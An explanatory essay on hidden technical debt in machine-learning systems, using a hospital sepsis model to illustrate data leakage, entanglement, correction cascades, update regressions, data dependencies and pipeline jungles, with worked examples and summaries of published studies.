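# Hidden technical debt in machine-learning systems: leakage, labels, cohorts and entangled pipelines

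## What technical debt means in a machine-learning system

Technical debt is the future maintenance work that a software team creates by choosing a quick solution now. Programmers have used the term since the 1990s. In 2014 and 2015, a group of engineers at Google extended it to machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They argued that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of other software plus others of their own, which lie mostly outside the learning code, in the data and in the connections between components.

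### A model that predicts sepsis

A hospital that wants a warning when a patient is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can train a model on records of past admissions. From each record, its engineers work out the model's inputs, called features, such as age, temperature, heart rate and the latest blood lactate. They also apply a rule to each record to give it a label, "sepsis" or "no sepsis", which is the outcome the model has to predict. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its outputs closer to the labels. The trained model turns a new patient's features into a score between 0 and 1.

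The pipeline is the series of steps that software uses to turn raw records into rows of data. The software fetches the records from several databases, matches laboratory results to patients, converts units, fills in missing values and applies the label rule. Once the model is in use, most of these steps run again every hour for every patient on the ward.

A model can do well on the patients it learned from by memorising them, so engineers keep some patients back as test data. They fit the model on the remaining training data and score it on the test data. To compare several models before choosing one, they can use cross-validation. They divide the training data into, say, five parts, fit on four and score on the fifth, repeat until each part has been used once for scoring, and average the five results. They leave the test data unused until the end. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning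 Workflows*, gives about ten lines of ordinary code that break this rule. The code fits two kinds of model and scores both on the test data, and the researcher reports the better one. Roth compares this to a student grading their own homework. Part of the better model's lead is luck with those particular patients, so the reported score is too high, and the code runs without a warning.

Suppose the test data hold 10,000 admissions, 500 of them with sepsis, and the hospital raises an alert whenever a patient's score passes a threshold. If 1,000 patients trigger an alert and 300 of them develop sepsis, then precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, is 30%. Recall, the share of positive cases that the model flags, is 300 out of 500, or 60%. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Accuracy is of little use here, because a model that never raised an alert would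 be correct for 95% of patients.

A fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two septic patients score 0.8 and 0.3, and three patients without sepsis score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The septic patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though an alert threshold of 0.5 would then flag no one.

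### Cunningham's metaphor

The comparison with debt goes back to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who wrote in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992) that "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds development if a rewrite follows promptly. Otherwise, every minute programmers spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest, which can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

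Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, gives the example of a new software feature that would take four days to add to a clean code base but takes six in a confusing one. The two extra days are the interest, and the five days it would take to clean up the code are the principal. Cleaning up first means that one feature takes nine days instead of six, but three similar features take seventeen days instead of eighteen. Fowler adds that nobody can measure these quantities objectively and that estimates of them are poor. The analogy is also imperfect because a lender charges interest as time passes, whereas bad code slows programmers only when they have to work on it, so a messy module that nobody touches can stay as it is.

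### The argument of the Google engineers

Google researchers first made this argument in a workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, in which Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) warned against treating the quick wins of machine learning as free. The fuller version, which people usually cite, appeared at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described a pattern they had seen across live systems, in which building and launching is fast and cheap while maintenance is difficult and expensive.

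Programmers keep ordinary software manageable by dividing it into components with strict boundaries, so that they can rework one without disturbing the rest. A compiler checks that the pieces fit, and a colleague reads the changed lines. Sculley and colleagues point out that people use machine learning in exactly the cases where they cannot specify the desired behaviour without reference to data. Nobody at the hospital can write down what the sepsis model should return for a given patient. The model learns this from data, so if the laboratory recalibrates an analyser, the model's behaviour changes even though there is no code edit for a reviewer to read. Compilers can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but Sculley and colleagues found comparable tools for data far less common. They concluded that the usual ways of reducing technical debt in code, such as tidying it and adding unit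 tests (small automatic checks of single functions), are not enough for debt at the level of the whole system.

This also makes Fowler's remark about modules that nobody touches less reassuring. Sculley and colleagues observe that the outside world is rarely stable and that its background rate of change creates maintenance work. A hospital could freeze its sepsis code for a year and still need to do maintenance at the end of it, because patients, instruments and recording habits would have changed. Since interest accrues with time even when the code stays the same, the comparison with a loan is closer for machine learning than for ordinary software.

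The paper's one figure has become better known than its text. It shows a small black box for the learning code surrounded by much larger boxes for everything else, including configuration, data collection, feature extraction, serving infrastructure and monitoring. The engineers write that a mature system might end up at most 5% learning code and at least 95% "glue code", their name for the code that carries data into and out of a general-purpose package. Hospitals have this problem too. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of one hospital model, notes that electronic health record systems often cannot run complex models without significant investment in infrastructure, and that maintenance costs continue after launch.

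The 5% figure deserves less weight than it usually gets. In *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024) examined 2,928 open-source Python systems and classed, on average, 42% of the source files and 34% of the functions as related to machine learning. In a smaller sample that they sorted by hand, an average of 24% of functions were related to machine learning in the systems that used it to do something for an end user. These percentages are only loosely comparable with the 5%, because the researchers counted any function that calls a machine-learning library, which would include some of what the Google engineers call glue, and because most of the projects are libraries, not mature company products. Ordinary code is still the larger part in both accounts, but how much larger depends on the system and on what counts as machine-learning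 code.

The 2015 paper sorts the debt into these categories:

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Entanglement | A change to one input or setting alters the effect of the others |
| Correction cascades | A team patches one model with a second model on top, and then cannot improve either alone |
| Undeclared consumers | Other systems use the model's predictions without its owners' knowledge |
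| Data dependencies | The model relies on inputs that others can change, or on inputs it hardly needs |
| Feedback loops | The model's outputs change the data it later learns from |
| Glue code | Supporting code ties the system to the quirks of one package |
| Pipeline jungles | Data preparation grows piece by piece into a tangle of joins and intermediate files |
| Dead experimental codepaths | Abandoned experiments remain as live branches in production code |
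| Abstraction debt | The field lacks standard ways to describe a data stream, a model or a prediction |
| Configuration debt | Settings multiply, and nobody reviews or tests them |
| Changes in the external world | A threshold or pattern from the training period stops holding |
| Other debts | Untested input data, results that nobody can reproduce, manual upkeep of many models, a culture that does not reward simplification |

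Configuration is another source of technical debt. In examples that seem drawn from experience, one feature has wrong values for four days in September, another does not exist before 7 October, and a third needs different code before and after 1 November because the log format changed.

### What kind of evidence this is

The 2015 paper is an experience report from a single company, Google. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a "conceptual essay" in its comparison of the literature. The 2015 paper reports no experiments, incident counts or comparisons between systems. The only loss it quantifies occurred outside Google, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. The paper acknowledges that the debt metaphor provides no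 strict metric to track over time, and instead offers questions such as how precisely a team can measure the impact of a new change. It also warns that a team's speed does not prove its debt is low, since moving quickly often creates the debt.

Later researchers have mostly added to the list. Bogner and colleagues reviewed 21 papers in a mapping study and added data, model, configuration and ethics debt, as summarised in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2025). Tukur and colleagues identified 31 types from 60 studies. Many engineers recognise these categories, which is some evidence that they are real, but a hospital can't use that to work out what any one of them will cost.

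The 2015 paper leaves out problems that matter to anyone who builds predictive models from records. It never uses the word "leakage". Data leakage means training or testing a model with information it would not have in real use, or testing it in a way that does not match real use. Roth's homework example is one case. The paper also does not discuss how a team defines its labels or its cohort, the set of patients whom the inclusion and exclusion rules admit to the dataset. It mentions "data selection" only in a list of things that can change everything else.

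Roth has since described leakage as structural debt of the kind that conventional tools and documentation cannot reveal. The case for treating labels as debt is equally strong. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) cautions that good performance on a label is only as good as the criteria behind it, and that medical definitions change as understanding does. A rule for what counts as sepsis, or for which patients to include, shapes the model as much as any feature does. Another group often maintains the rule, and no compiler checks it. Data dependencies counted as debt in 2015 for the same reasons.

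### Debt or plain mistake

Some programmers think that much of this should not be called technical debt. Cunningham had in mind a sensible decision to ship on partial understanding and then revise. In a 2009 video, transcribed in Nielsen (2020), *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he said "I'm never in favor of writing code poorly". Robert Martin argued the same year that a mess is not a debt. Laszlo (2022), in *Article Review*, makes a similar objection to the Google engineers' 2014 paper, arguing that technical debt is a calculated risk and that some of the paper's items are "outright errors that should be avoided". Laszlo regards feedback loops as part of the inherent difficulty of the problem. He also objects to the 95% figure, arguing that a team that dismisses most of its code as glue will not look after it.

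I think Fowler (2009), in *Technical Debt Quadrant*, is right to judge the debt metaphor by its usefulness, and it remains useful if it includes debt that people take on without knowing it. Fowler sorts debts by whether they are deliberate or inadvertent, and prudent or reckless. Martin, writing as Uncle Bob (2009), came to agree with most of this in *We must ship now and deal with consequences*, which calls the inadvertent and imprudent kind the most common. An ill-chosen label is like a deliberate shortcut in that both cause little trouble at first and much more later, when other work depends on them.

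The objectors have a practical point, because a team can write down a shortcut it chose and schedule the repair, but it has to find a mistake before it can do either. The debt metaphor can also mislead people about where costs come from. *Searching for Technical Debt*, a study of 40 of the most costly and complex issues in two conventional software projects, traced the high cost to organisation and coordination, and found no technical compromises that could explain it.

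### Why nothing breaks

Ordinary software often fails in ways people notice, such as a crash or a total that does not add up, but a fault in a machine-learning system can go unnoticed. Suppose the hospital laboratory starts reporting lactate in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, so that a worrying 36 becomes a 4. Both values are decimal numbers, so the code still compiles and the pipeline runs on schedule. Sculley and colleagues list storing everything as bare numbers among their warning signs. The model now returns a sepsis risk of 0.12 for a patient who would have scored 0.7 the day before. Nobody can tell by looking that 0.12 is wrong, because it is the correct score for plenty of patients. Even if the patient then develops sepsis, that is little evidence of a fault, because about one in eight patients with a correct score of 0.12 should develop it. The fault becomes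 visible only when someone compares scores with known outcomes across many patients.

Unit tests would not have helped much, because every function still does what its programmer intended. They are also scarce. Only a third of the systems Sens and colleagues studied had any unit tests, and in those systems the tests directly exercised a median of 6% of the functions.

The test score is no safeguard against faults in a pipeline that prepares both the training data and the test data, because a fault affects both sets. Sometimes the fault raises the score. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, cites a sepsis tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, that used antibiotics as a feature. Doctors give antibiotics to patients they already suspect of having sepsis, so the feature partly records the diagnosis the model is supposed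 to predict. An engineer who adds such a feature and sees the AUROC rise will probably keep it.

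## Why changing one part of a model changes the rest

An engineer who discovers the antibiotics feature in a sepsis model will want to delete it. Deleting it affects the rest of the model, because the learning algorithm chose all the other weights with that feature present. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They apply the phrase to adding or removing a feature, a shift in one feature's values, and changes to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection. They present it as a lesson from experience, but for a simple model, a few lines of algebra prove it and show when it fails to hold.

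### Features that share the work

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that an outcome y really does depend on two features:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise

The noise is unrelated to either feature. If an engineer drops x₂ and refits the model by least squares, the standard method of making the squared errors as small as possible, the weight on x₁ becomes Cov(x₁, y) / Var(x₁). Var(x₁) is the variance of x₁, a measure of its spread, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Putting the formula for y into the covariance gives b₁Var(x₁) + b₂Cov(x₁, x₂), since the noise contributes nothing. Dividing by Var(x₁) gives the new weight:

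b₁ + b₂ Cov(x₁, x₂) / Var(x₁)

Let x₁ be heart rate and x₂ temperature, each rescaled to have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them and a weight of 1 on each. The covariance is also 0.8, so dropping temperature raises the weight on heart rate from 1 to 1.8. Heart rate matters no more to the patient than before, but its weight now also accounts for the part of temperature that it predicts. The part it cannot predict has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and is added to the noise. The two features together explained a variance of 3.6, so the smaller model is only a little worse, losing a tenth of the explained variance.

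The problem appears later, because 1.8 is the right weight only while the two features stay as strongly correlated as they were. If the ward starts admitting many patients on beta-blockers, which slow the heart regardless of temperature, the correlation might fall to 0.3. The best weight would then be 1.3, but the model would still use 1.8.

If the covariance is zero, dropping x₂ does not change b₁. Sculley and colleagues write that no inputs are ever really independent, and that is close to true of hospital records, where very sick patients have many abnormal values at once. The change can still be small, however. At a correlation of 0.05, b₁ would move only from 1 to 1.05.

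### A correct repair that does harm

Entanglement also means that a model can depend on an error. Suppose a laboratory analyser has always reported double the true lactate, and that the proper weight on true lactate is 1. Trained on the doubled values, the model learns a weight of 0.5. For a patient whose true lactate is 6, the recorded value is 12, and it adds 0.5 × 12 = 6 to the score, which is correct.

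A technician then repairs the analyser. The record for the same patient now shows 6, and lactate's contribution to the score falls to 3. The measurement is now correct, but every patient with high lactate gets a score that is too low. Sculley and colleagues describe the general case, in which an input is miscalibrated until someone silently corrects it. Refitting the model on new records restores the proper weight, but the model's owners have to know about the repair, and they may not if another team controls the input.

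### When retraining does not help

Refitting is no cure if the improvement itself has removed something useful. Engineers often average the predictions of several models, an arrangement called an ensemble, because the models' errors partly cancel. With two models whose errors are e₁ and e₂, the error of the average has variance

[Var(e₁) + Var(e₂) + 2 Cov(e₁, e₂)] / 4

Consider a system that averages the predictions of two models built by different teams. If the models' errors are independent and each has variance 1, the error of the average has variance 0.5. One team then cuts its model's error variance to 0.81, perhaps by copying the other team's training data, and the two models' errors now have a correlation of 0.6. Their covariance is 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.54, so the variance of the average becomes (0.81 + 1 + 1.08) / 4, or about 0.72. This is 44% higher than before, even though the changed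 model's own error variance fell by 19%.

The hospital could stop using equal weights, but even the best weighting, 0.63 for the improved model and 0.37 for the other, leaves the variance at 0.71. With equal weights, any correlation above about 0.11 between the two models' errors would have cancelled the whole gain from improving one model. Each team checks its own model's error, so one would see an improvement and the other would see no change.

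### Models built on other models

A team can also create this kind of dependency on purpose, to save time. Suppose the hospital's sepsis model scores dialysis patients 0.2 too high. The kidney unit doesn't own the model, so it trains a small second model that takes the first one's score as input and learns to subtract 0.2. Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such patches a correction cascade. Each patch is quick to build but makes the model underneath harder to improve.

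Six months later, the central team adds dialysis status as a feature, and its scores for these patients become correct. The kidney unit is still subtracting 0.2, so its own scores are now 0.2 too low. If the unit removes its patch before the central team's release, its scores are 0.2 too high again. Either change alone makes the unit's predictions worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock. The two teams can escape it only by switching on the same day, and a third model built on the second would involve a third team. Sculley and colleagues recommend either adding features to the original model that let it tell the cases apart or building a separate model. The first option takes the central team's time for a local problem, and the second adds a model to maintain, trained on far fewer patients.

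A model may have undeclared consumers, people or programs that use its output without its owners' knowledge. For example, if a hospital's sepsis model writes its scores to a shared database table, a colleague may write a program that reserves an intensive-care bed whenever a score passes 0.6. Any change to the model then also changes how the hospital allocates beds. Undeclared consumers can also create feedback loops.

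In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) simulated how updating a model can harm a system that uses its output. An accounts department runs receipts through an off-the-shelf text-recognition model and compares the results with a list of fake company names such as "G00gle", spelled with zeros. The researchers trained one model on a small clean set of character images and a second on five times as many, with 25% label noise that confused the letter "o" with the digit "0" and "i" with "l". Overall accuracy, the only change the model's developers would have seen, rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit "0" fell from 89% to 10%. From the accuracy on each character, the researchers calculated the chance of misreading at least one character in a listed name. For "G00gle" it rose from 85% to 99%. For "ZUP", a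 fake of the drink 7up, it rose from 49% to 85%, although none of the noise involved the letter Z.

### Improving one part of a larger system

Many products chain several models together, and researchers have measured how improving one part affects the whole system. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture. A language model turns the words into 500 candidate captions without access to the picture, and a reranker picks the best one. The researchers paid online workers to correct one part's output by hand, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had workers rate the captions for 1,000 images.

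| Part that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers wrongly assumed that the detector was the part most worth improving. Some correct repairs even did harm. Correcting only the detector's nouns gave 69.1%, more than correcting both nouns and verbs, while correcting only the verbs gave 57.1%, slightly less than no repair. Differences of about a point on 1,000 images could be chance, but individual cases show how the harm arises. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". After workers removed that word, the language model, which assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses, produced a worse caption about a person. The full round of corrections cost $1,850. The method works only where people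 can read and correct what passes between the parts.

Those researchers did not retrain the later parts after each repair, and retraining might have removed some of the harm. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied harm that remains after retraining. They define a self-defeating improvement as one that makes a model better by its own measure but makes a model that depends on it worse, even after the second model is retrained. In their example from self-driving cars, one model estimates depth from a pair of cameras, and two others use the estimates to find cars and pedestrians. They changed the depth model's training objective, which cut its error from 1.28 to 1.21, and then retrained the detectors, using two designs for each task. Average precision for cars, a score out of 100, fell from 39.9 to 38.8 with one design and from 33.6 to 32.8 with the other. For pedestrians,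 in a bird's-eye view of the scene, it fell from 38.5 to 31.5 and from 50.5 to 48.3. In a three-dimensional view, the score of one of the two pedestrian detectors did not change.

The causes differed for cars and pedestrians. The new objective made the depth model more accurate close to the camera but less accurate far away, where most cars are. This removed information that the car detector needed, and retraining could not restore it. The researchers scored pedestrian detection only within 20 metres, where depth had improved, but they had also trained the pedestrian detector on distant people, whose outlines were now noisier. After they removed distant pedestrians from its training data, the new depth model raised the second design's score from 51.8 to 54.0. Wu and colleagues note that a later model may also fail to benefit from a better input because its form is too simple or because it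 has too few training examples to learn to use that input.

The car detector lost only about a point, and with perfect depth measurements it would have reached 68.1, so better depth usually helps a great deal. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) assumes, to make its analysis possible, that a better model in one module can only help the others. That is a reasonable assumption on average, but the captioning and driving results are counterexamples, and a team can't know in advance whether it will hold for their system.

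A part can also do its own job well and still make the whole system worse. *QUIVER* (2026), one company's account of a single live question-answering pipeline, describes a reranker whose output varied about twice as much between identical runs as that of the next most variable stage. After the team removed the reranker, the final answers were better, varied less between runs, and arrived sooner. The reranker would have passed standard reranking tests.

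When several parts of a pipeline are faulty, repairing one may have no visible effect on the final result. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) tested AI agents on a chain of analysis steps using laboratory recordings. Some agents could reliably do the final statistical comparison as a separate task, but none passed it when they had to run the whole chain. The researchers then replaced the agents' poor body-tracking results with correct ones, and the final step still failed every time, so the final result alone could not show whether body tracking mattered.

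### Updates that break what used to work

Updating a model can affect the people who use it as well as other components, because what they have learned about the old version may no longer hold. Programmers call a new version of software backward compatible if whatever relied on the old one still works. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to predictions. Its compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right.

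Researchers tested how updating an AI assistant affects the people who use it, with an online game in which paid players judged whether objects were defective. The assistant's advice was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting good advice and lost 16 cents for accepting bad advice. They could also work out the true answer themselves and earn nothing. Accepting all the advice earned nothing on average, so players had to learn where the assistant failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. When the updated assistant made mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly, players did worse than a group whose assistant never changed. When the update introduced no new kinds of mistake, players did better than that group. The experiment shows that a more accurate assistant can lower a team's results, but it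 doesn't show how often this happens at work, because the game was artificial and the penalty for accepting bad advice was steep.

The same researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 records and then on 5,000. Its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was 0.40, so the new model got 60% of the old one's correct cases wrong. A model trained on 200 records is unusually poor, so the loss is probably larger than in most real updates. A small neural network had a compatibility score of 0.76 on the same task.

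Retraining a model can break some correct predictions even when nobody changes anything of substance. Srivastava and colleagues trained a logistic regression twice on the same 6,000 credit-risk records, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Average accuracy was 70.5% both times, but the second model got 5.5% of the cases wrong that the first had got right. Any measurement of what an update breaks should use the loss from changing only the seed as its baseline.

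Recent experiments show the same pattern in newer systems. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5, a net gain of about 63 questions. It gained about 430 correct answers but lost 365 that Qwen2.5 had got right. Some of those losses must be lucky guesses by Qwen2.5 that Qwen3 didn't repeat, since the models answered without showing any reasoning and Qwen2.5 got fewer than half the questions right. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) studied retrievers, the search components that find passages for a language model to read. They replaced a keyword-matching method called BM25 with each of three neural retrievers,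 on three collections of questions and at five lengths of result list. In all 45 settings, the new retriever found relevant passages for more questions than BM25 did, but missed them for some questions that BM25 had handled.

| Update | Overall result | Formerly correct cases lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths, 200 to 5,000 training records (Bansal and colleagues) | AUROC 0.68 to 0.77 | 60% |
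| Credit risk, new random seed only (Srivastava and colleagues) | Accuracy 70.5% both times | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, general knowledge (Sheng and Lu) | Up 2.1 points | 29.3% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics (Sheng and Lu) | Up 9.2 points | 4.2% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, harder mathematics (Sheng and Lu) | Up 1.8 points | 55.2% |
| BM25 to E5, general questions, ten passages (Irankhah and Arif) | 1,600 to 2,959 of 3,452 questions | 3.9% |
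| BM25 to BGE, financial questions, ten passages (Irankhah and Arif) | 306 to 462 of 648 questions | 9.2% |

The overall gain is a poor guide to the loss. The retriever results also suggest that much of the loss may never reach a user. Irankhah and Arif gave the retrieved passages to a language model and checked its answers. Where the new retriever had lost the relevant passage, a right answer turned wrong in only 15% to 21% of cases. The share was this low mostly because the language model had often been wrong with the old passages too. The answers that turned wrong came to at most about half a percent of all the questions BM25 had handled, though the test covered only one small language model and one collection. Srivastava and colleagues accept that giving up compatibility for accuracy can be sensible where mistakes do little harm.

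Engineers can train a new model to preserve the old model's correct predictions. Bansal and colleagues added a training penalty that counts an error more heavily if the old model was right on that case. A modest penalty improved compatibility with almost no loss of performance, while a large one gave up much of the new model's performance gain. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that must learn additional categories. On the ImageNet photograph collection, ordinary retraining turned 9.2% of the test images in the old categories from right to wrong. Their method cut this to 6.1% with the same overall error, but it needs the old model and an extra new model, trained in the usual way, as references.

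Another option is to keep the old model running. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of requests that looked most at risk back to the old version. In three trials, this recovered 27% to 31% of the lost answers but also discarded correct new ones, and accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. They chose the warning signals after seeing the results, and because those signals compare the two versions, both models have to process every request. For retrievers, Irankhah and Arif merged the old and new rankings into one list of ten passages. On the general questions, this cut the number that BGE broke from 97 to 23, but also reduced its net gain from 1,177 questions to 873. On a collection that requires combining facts from several articles, merging improved both figures.

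### Isolation, slices and access limits

Sculley and colleagues propose two defences against entanglement, and each has a drawback. One is to isolate models and combine their outputs. This suits problems that divide naturally, such as separate models for separate sets of categories, but when two models predict the same thing, the combination depends on their errors staying uncorrelated, as in the averaging example. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, planted faults in multi-component AI systems and found that isolating the components reduced how far the damage spread by 64%. But they tested faults, whereas the depth model in the driving example was working as its designers intended.

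Separate components make it easier to try one change at a time. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), an account of twelve months of running such systems for businesses, recommends testing a new component on part of the live traffic and comparing results for the whole system. Measuring models individually had misled the operators, because a model could meet its own response-time target and still make the overall answer late. Each comparison covers only one combination of parts, and five parts with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. *CAFE* (2026) therefore varies several parts together in a planned design and estimates how much each contributes to quality. *Optimas* (2025) instead trains a separate scoring rule for each part, chosen to agree with the quality of the final result, because running the whole system for every trial takes a lot of compute.

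The other defence against entanglement that Sculley and colleagues propose is to monitor changes in a model's predictions as they occur. They suggest measuring by slice, such as age group or ward, so that a gain in one place cannot hide a loss in another. Someone has to choose the slices, and a loss can go unnoticed if they choose badly. Srivastava and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then added data in which they had flipped many of the labels on comedies. Over a range of noise levels, accuracy rose on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies, so a team that sliced only by label would have approved the update. Comparing the old and new models case by case does not require choosing slices in advance. At the highest noise level in that range, comedies made up 59.5% of the cases that the old model got right and the new one got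 wrong, against 20% without the noise. This comparison does require cases with known outcomes, however, and figures for small slices are unreliable. If a ward has 50 septic patients and the model's recall there is 60%, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so a real fall of ten points could easily be mistaken for chance.

Sculley and colleagues propose guarding against undeclared consumers by restricting access to a model's output or requiring formal service agreements. They warn that without barriers, engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is most convenient. These controls delay every legitimate user and add the work of handling requests, and Sculley and colleagues give no figures on how many hidden users the controls would find. Registering users only gives the owners a list of people to warn. In the receipt example, the accounts department would still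 have had to run its list of fake names through the new text-recognition model before the switch.

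## Dependence on data from other systems

The people who supply a model's inputs may not know that the model exists, just as its owners may not know who uses its output. The hospital laboratory, the admissions office and the company that sells the record system all produce data for the sepsis model, and they change their own systems for their own reasons. Sculley and colleagues call this a data dependency. They argue that data dependencies cause more problems than dependencies between pieces of code because they are harder to detect. For example, if the laboratory changes the meaning of a column, the pipeline still reads it.

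### One feature from the laboratory to the model

Suppose that one of the sepsis model's features is the number of abnormal laboratory results a patient has had in the past 24 hours. The laboratory's system stores each result with a flag, H for high or L for low. The pipeline selects the flagged results and matches them to patients by hospital number, a step that programmers call a join. It then counts the results from the past 24 hours, fills in 0 where it finds none, writes the count to a log and passes it to the model. A change elsewhere can corrupt the count at every step:

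| Step | Change elsewhere | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting results | The laboratory adds a new flag, HH, for dangerously high results | The most serious results are missing |
| Join | The admissions office drops leading zeros, so 417 no longer matches 00417 | 0 |
| Join | The admissions software creates a second row for patients who change wards | Every result counts twice |
| Time window | The laboratory starts recording times on a clock four hours ahead | Results from the latest four hours are missing |
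| Default value | A network fault delays the laboratory's data | 0 |

None of these changes causes an error message, and a count of 0 is an ordinary value because many patients have no abnormal results.

The effect on the prediction can be large. A logistic model adds up its weighted features and a constant, as a linear model does, and converts the total z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

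Suppose patients have five abnormal results on average and the model gives the count a weight of 0.8. A patient with five abnormal results and a z of 0 has a predicted risk of 50%. If the count silently becomes 0, z falls by 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the predicted risk falls to 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 2%. With an alert threshold of 50%, a patient with five abnormal results would trigger an alert only if their correct predicted risk was above 98%. Alerts would almost stop, and staff might think that fewer patients were at risk.

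An engineer might fill gaps with the average count, 5, instead of 0. If the join failed, patients with five abnormal results would keep their correct scores, but a patient with ten would score below the correct 50%, and a patient with none would score above the correct 2%. Sculley and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted rate of an outcome with the observed rate, which would quickly detect gaps filled with zeros but could miss gaps filled with averages. They acknowledge that a model that always predicts the average rate would pass this check.

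### Inputs that change and inputs nobody needs

An input can change even if its owners never edit any code. It may come from another model that is retrained regularly, or from a lookup table that someone recalculates as new data arrive. One such table is the laboratory's table of normal ranges, which determines which results get an H. Sculley and colleagues describe a common defence, keeping a frozen copy of the input and switching to a new version only after checking it. But the copy goes out of date, and someone has to maintain several versions. If the laboratory buys an analyser with a different normal range, the frozen table will flag the wrong patients until the model's owners approve the new one.

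They also want data suppliers to commit to a standard of service that takes the model into account, and to pass on any alerts. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by a Google engineer, suggests a simpler step, which is to tell data owners where and when the model needs their data. Both proposals require the model's owners to know who their suppliers are, which is hard if the data pass through several systems first.

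Some inputs add risk and almost no benefit. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a company changes its product numbering system and keeps both the old and new numbers as features in its model. New products have only a new number, but the model still relies on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's predictions for those products go wrong.

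The same thing can happen with the laboratory count. Suppose the hospital changes its database and, during the move, the model receives the count twice, in an old column and a new one. Many learning methods give two such features equal credit, so each gets a weight of 0.4. When someone stops filling the old column, z falls by 0.4 × 5 = 2 for the average patient, and a risk of 50% becomes 12%. Keeping the old column had no benefit, because a model trained without it would have made the same predictions while both columns were filled.

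Models can end up with unneeded features in several ways. A new feature can make an old one redundant without anyone noticing. A team in a hurry may test ten features as a group and keep all ten because the group helps. Researchers may also accept a feature for a tiny gain in accuracy. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly retraining the model with each feature left out in turn to find those it does not need, which means training 200 models if there are 200 features. If two features hold the same laboratory count, either would look useless while the other was present, and deleting both would lose the information. It is therefore safer to remove one feature at a time and then repeat the test.

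### Glue code, pipeline jungles and configuration

Much of the code that carries these inputs is written to suit a particular machine-learning package. If the package cannot handle missing values, engineers write code to fill them in, and other code comes to rely on the filled values. Such glue code makes it hard to switch packages, so Sculley and colleagues advise putting a standard interface around the package so that only the code behind the interface has to change.

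A pipeline jungle is glue code for data preparation that has grown piecemeal. The laboratory count might begin as a single database query. Later, an engineer adds a file of results from a second laboratory, then a script that removes test patients, then a join to a table that a colleague exported in March. Each addition is reasonable, but engineers can test the result only by running the whole pipeline, which takes a lot of resources. Sculley and colleagues think the remedy is to design data collection and feature extraction together, even if this means scrapping the old pipeline. They suggest that one cause may be too sharp a division between the researchers who build models and the engineers who run them.

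The interview study *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) describes "tribal knowledge" about pipelines, which builds up because engineers change a pipeline quickly to fix a bug and do not document the change.

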